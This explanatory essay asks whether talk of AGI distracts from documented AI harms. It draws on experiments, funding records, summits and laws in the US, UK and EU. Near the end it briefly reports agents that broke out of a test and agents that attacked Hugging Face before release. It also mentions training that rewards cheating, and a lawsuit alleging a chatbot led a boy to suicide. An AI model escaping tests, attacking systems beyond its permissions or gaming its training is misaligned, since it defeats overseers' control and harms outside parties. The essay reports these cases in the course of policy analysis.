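A record of underestimating progress is also better evidence about when AGI might arrive than about how dangerous it would be. An earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare, but deciding whether AGI would be catastrophic requires further evidence.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat the forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. This is sensible because the same researchers can date nearly the same event to 2042 or 2098. A government that prepared only for the later date would have little time to change course if the earlier one proved right.

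## Does talk of AGI draw attention from documented harms?

Preparing for several AGI scenarios takes officials, money and legislative time that a government could spend on harms AI has already caused. Critics made this complaint in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Timnit Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), warned in a reply that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and said the letter addressed none of the harms from systems already in use.

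The distraction argument, as people usually call this complaint, has four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of AGI takes a share of them.
3. Without that talk, the share would go to documented harms.
4. Documented harms deserve it more.

If all four claims are true, people should talk less about AGI. DAIR applied the argument to both promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse, but the two could have different effects. Someone who fears AGI usually wants stricter rules for AI companies, while someone who expects AGI to cure diseases has a reason to want them relaxed.

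### Harms already on record

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters because a face-recognition program had wrongly matched his licence photograph to a shoplifter on a security video. They held him for about 30 hours. The city later paid him $300,000 to settle his lawsuit.

Newer harms come from systems that generate pictures and conversation. The AAAI report mentions romance scams in which AI changes the scammer's face during a live video call. It also cites the case of a mother who sued a chatbot's maker in 2024, claiming that the chatbot had led her son to kill himself.

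The evidence in these cases varies in strength. Nobody disputes the mistake in Detroit, whereas a lawsuit begins as an allegation. DAIR's broader list of ongoing harms includes worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Some harms on the critics' own list are therefore partly speculative. Researchers can count wrongful arrests, but a warning about concentrated power is partly a forecast of what a few companies will do with it.

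None of these harms depends on AGI; the program in Detroit, for example, could only compare faces. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the pause letter had cited, objected that its supporters were overlooking people already suffering. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

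### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

The best test so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

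Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

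The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Question about immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
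| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How significant would the impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in the table met the usual 5% standard. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed it, at 5.1%.

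That fall is the only result that favours the critics. People who had just read about extinction thought bias, misinformation and similar harms would matter somewhat less. But people in the same experiment also rated those harms as more likely, and the fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. In a simple average of the May and June results, perceived impact fell by about 0.15 points and perceived likelihood rose by about 0.2, both very small changes on a ten-point scale.

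Participants already thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, so fear of extinction had not displaced their other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and
similarly report that concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and that years of warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. They want more public pressure on AI policy, so they have a practical reason to care which messages work.

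### What an opinion experiment leaves open

Hoes concluded, in comments to the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and took the experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

The experiments cannot support so broad a conclusion. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants also rated immediate harms that the questionnaire listed, so the experiments measured how people judge a harm once it has been mentioned. Much of the distraction argument is about harms that are never mentioned. For example, an editor with room for one story about AI may print the one about extinction and drop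 the one about a wrongful arrest.

Institutions also have firmer limits on their attention than individuals do. Suppose a parliamentary committee has 20 days a year for hearings on AI. Voters can become more worried about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but each day the committee spends on one leaves less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, makes the same distinction. It counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

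A committee has a fixed number of hearing days, which supports the premise that attention is limited, but this does not show that a day spent on AGI would otherwise have gone to wrongful arrests. The committee might have spent it on rural broadband, or might never have scheduled hearings on AI if talk of extinction had not alarmed its chair.

### Where attention and money went after 2023

Existential risk almost certainly took a share of politicians' attention in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It notes that the subject had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament.

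It is harder to establish what that share displaced. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed critics' claims that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, and turning the attention of companies and legislators towards future systems. They found little support for any of these claims. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also gained great influence over policy, while playing down risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, the company took it offline, because an embarrassing present harm threatens a brand more than a remote one does.

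One of the paper's seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to check the paper's argument closely, and the argument has a gap. Swoboda and colleagues often reject a causal claim because it is unproven, though it has not been disproven either. The Google example shows that companies react to bad publicity, which is little help to people whose injuries never make the news.

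For data on attention and funding, they rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, which covered only the months after that spring's surge of concern and is now mainly of historical interest. It found that online searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations had mostly held steady or increased, and that grants had continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two.

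These figures show that support for work on documented harms did not collapse. Talk of AGI could still have drawn some support away, because ChatGPT had made every subject connected with AI more popular, and that growth could hide the loss. For example, an organisation whose income grew by half might have doubled its income if funders had heard less about extinction.

The source of the money is better evidence against the critics. Much of the funding for research on existential risk comes from donors close to effective altruism. If those donors had never heard of AGI, many would probably have paid for pandemic prevention or malaria nets, and few would have given the money to DAIR. So the premise that the money would otherwise fund work on documented harms looks doubtful for private philanthropy. It is more plausible for a government department with a fixed AI budget.

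The United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is one of the critics' better examples. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. This explains part of the imbalance, but companies sell hiring software and image generators across borders, so the harms from these products could also have filled an international agenda.

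Soon after the summit, Britain's House of Lords took a different view, concluding that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords inquiry judged catastrophic risks less likely but did not rule them out.

### Promises of AGI in Washington and Brussels

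Most of this evidence concerns warnings. Governments also hear about AGI as something to build, and here the connection with public policy is closer.

On 21 January 2025, President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a programme to build data centres for OpenAI. The companies behind it committed $100 billion for immediate use. OpenAI's *Announcing the Stargate Project* says that the partners look forward to developing "AI—and in particular AGI—for the benefit of all of humanity". RTÉ reported that Altman told Trump they could not build AGI in the United States without him. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was calling the project critical to AGI when people had not agreed on what AGI was.

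The day before, Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which addressed risks to consumers, workers and national security (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*). Swoboda and colleagues had used that order as a leading example of politicians attending to bias, fraud and lost jobs, so part of their evidence became outdated in the month their paper appeared.

The Republican Party had pledged to repeal the order in its platform of July 2024, on the grounds that it hindered innovation, so the timing does not show that the promise of AGI caused the repeal. The order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Its repeal therefore weakened protection against both discrimination and extinction, and did not help people worried about one at the expense of people worried about the other.

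Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that policymakers who adopt the language of AGI lose sight of goals they could define and reach. His best example is the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden White House. During the interview, the definition of AGI shifted from a system that does almost anything a person can do at a computer to one that is very capable, and then to one that replaces people in mentally demanding jobs. Officials cannot easily decide how much funding AGI deserves if its meaning changes within one interview. Salvaggio also notes that labour unions have had little say in discussions of AGI, although its builders expect to transform work.

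In a speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it "already next year". In November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, saying that it relied on technology executives' marketing and that such hype could lead to harmful policy changes (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The announcement of their letter, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, also included the argument that the hype distracts from harms citizens already face, and listed discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental damage. More than 200 people later signed the letter (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy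 Off Course*, 2025).

Whether her forecast came true depends on what "approach" means. But the scientists objected to her evidence, and later progress does not answer that objection. It mattered that she was talking about a budget, because budget decisions are where a forecast can most directly divert money from something else. However, a sentence in a speech does not show that any programme lost money.

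In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Auditors could look for discrimination as well as loss of control, so whether the accord addresses documented harms largely depends on what the companies ask them to examine. But a voluntary promise gives an injured person no right to compensation, and the accord does not cover the specialist firms that sell face recognition to police.

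### Did laws on advanced AI replace laws on present harms?

The legislative record is mixed on whether talk of AGI displaces work on documented harms. If it did, legislators would probably pass laws on powerful models while neglecting deepfakes, chatbots and biased software.

| Place and date | Advanced AI | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | The governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models | He signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content |
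| California, 2025 | He signed SB 53, under which developers of the largest models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | He signed SB 243, which requires safeguards for users of companion chatbots |
| US federal government, 2025 | Trump revoked the 2023 order, including its reporting rules for powerful models | The same decision ended the order's measures on bias and fraud, but Congress passed the Take It Down Act against non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones |
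| European Union, 2025–26 | Duties on general-purpose models began to apply | The EU postponed duties on high-risk systems but banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material |

In the autumn of 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on present harms, within about two weeks of each other. A year earlier, he had signed bills on present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

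Europe fits the critics' account better. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assist the police. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives new starting dates for these duties of December 2027 and August 2028. The duties now starting in December 2027 were originally due in August 2026, so job applicants harmed by biased software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The duties on general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025.

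Shrishak and Birhane had complained that the Commission relied on the views of American technology executives, and the postponement gives some support to their complaint. But the Commission defended the delay mainly by citing unfinished technical standards and the cost to business. A government that wanted to help European companies compete could have made the same decision without any belief about AGI. If hype contributed, it more likely did so through the promise of a race worth winning than through fear of extinction, since people with that fear had no reason to want weaker rules for hiring software.

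In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked laws on chatbots as well as laws on catastrophic risk. The Senate removed the ban. This also suggests that opposition to regulation has been a greater threat to laws on documented harms than competition from laws on advanced AI has.

### Which harms deserve the next official?

Drawing attention away from documented harms does damage only if that attention would have done more good there. In the earlier example of a regulator choosing between preventing wrongful arrests and reducing a small chance of catastrophe, duties to identifiable victims could conflict with minimizing expected harm. Most real decisions are less stark because they concern where to assign the next official or grant, not how to divide the whole budget.

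Suppose a government has 200 officials working on discrimination by software and five working on loss of control over AI. A new official might be more useful on the smaller team, even if discrimination were the more serious problem overall, because a new member of the larger team is more likely to repeat a colleague's work and less likely to discover something nobody has looked at. But in a city where nobody checks how the police use face recognition, a new official might be more useful working on that.

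Critics make a strong point that documented harms have clearer remedies. Detroit's settlement with Williams bars the city's police from arresting anyone based solely on a face-recognition match. The rule requires few resources and directly addresses the mistake. Nobody can say with similar confidence which research would keep a superintelligent system under control. An hour spent on a documented harm is therefore more likely to achieve something, although it may achieve less than an hour that happened to prevent a catastrophe.

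Specialists don't agree on a ranking either, as the study by Saeri and colleagues found.

Another objection is about whose harms people document. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", but it also finds the usual emphasis on immediate harms inadequate. Its example is Kenya, where organised misinformation was a serious problem before large language models existed. A regulator that turned from AGI to documented harms could therefore still overlook most of the victims if only journalists and lawyers in rich countries had done the documenting.

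### Attempts to join the two concerns

Some researchers reject the choice between focusing on AGI and focusing on documented harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can make other existential risks worse even if AGI never arrives. False information that destroyed trust in health officials, for example, would make a pandemic more dangerous.

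Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A "decisive" risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk builds up as many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and insecure infrastructure, weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

Small harms could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a society suffers one severe shock every decade, and each shock has a 0.1% chance of destroying it. The risk over a century is about 1%. If accumulated damage from smaller harms, none of which would look like a threat to humanity on its own, raises the chance to 1% per shock, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%.

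The idea gives people who fear extinction a reason to work on disinformation and fragile infrastructure, but much less reason to work on cases like Robert Williams's arrest. His arrest was a serious wrong, yet it hardly affected civilisation's ability to survive a shock, and a regulator who ranked cases by their contribution to existential risk would put his near the bottom. Critics who distrust stories about machine takeover may also distrust a causal chain from deepfakes to the collapse of society, because nobody has observed that either.

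People who disagree about the future of AI can still support some of the same measures. DAIR supported some of the pause letter's recommendations, including ways to trace and watermark AI-generated media, and Gebru and her co-authors had proposed similar measures in 2021. DAIR also wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do. Someone who worries about loss of control could support all of these measures.

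Incident reporting could also serve both concerns. A single office could receive reports about a chatbot that harmed a child and about agents that broke out of a test, and in both cases it could order the company to preserve its records. Audits overlap less than the shared name suggests. An auditor looking for discrimination compares a system's decisions about different groups of people, while an auditor looking for deception needs access to the system's recorded reasoning and a secure place to test it. The same law could require both audits, but the same person could rarely do both.

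Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, consider the division between those two communities misleading. They point out that software which gradually draws people into conspiracy theories is both unsafe and unethical, and researchers from both communities have campaigned together against lethal autonomous weapons. The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI drew 700 people to its first conference in February 2025.

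In the AAAI survey, about 56% of those who answered thought the two communities should coordinate more effectively, though the other 44% did not necessarily want them kept apart. Joint conferences were the most popular way to coordinate, with 76% in favour, followed by education across disciplines, with 64%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 160, so about a third of the 475 people in the survey seem to have answered, and the 56% amounts to 89 of them. As elsewhere in the survey, respondents chose the topic themselves.

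The same respondents worried mostly about present problems. When asked for the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation and 59% chose privacy. In addition, 58% were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. If money is as scarce as they fear, researchers will still have to choose which problems to fund, even with better coordination.

### Trade-offs that remain

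A law written to address one of these concerns may not cover the other. Rules for frontier AI usually apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computing power to train, so they don't cover a face-recognition program that runs on an ordinary server. In explaining his 2024 veto, Newsom similarly argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Rules for hiring and policing have the opposite gap. They apply when somebody uses a system on the public, so they would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used them. Legislators who want to address both concerns need two sets of rules and enough staff to enforce them.

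Privacy creates a more direct conflict. To catch someone using a chatbot to plan a biological attack, a company has to monitor conversations, nearly all of which come from people who have done nothing wrong. Closer monitoring makes a catastrophe less likely but also makes personal data easier to misuse.

Openness can reduce some harms and increase others. If a company publishes a model's weights, independent researchers can test it for bias without asking permission, but criminals can also remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. DAIR wanted developers to disclose how they build their models, while people worried about weapons or cyberattacks might want them to keep some of those details secret.

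Engineers inside companies also have to choose between present harms and existential risk when they have time to work on only one before a release date. Swoboda and colleagues think the distraction argument mostly fails, but they concede that someone worried about present harms might want to remove biased and abusive material from the training data, while someone worried about existential risk might consider this ineffective. Removing that material would not stop later training from rewarding cheating.
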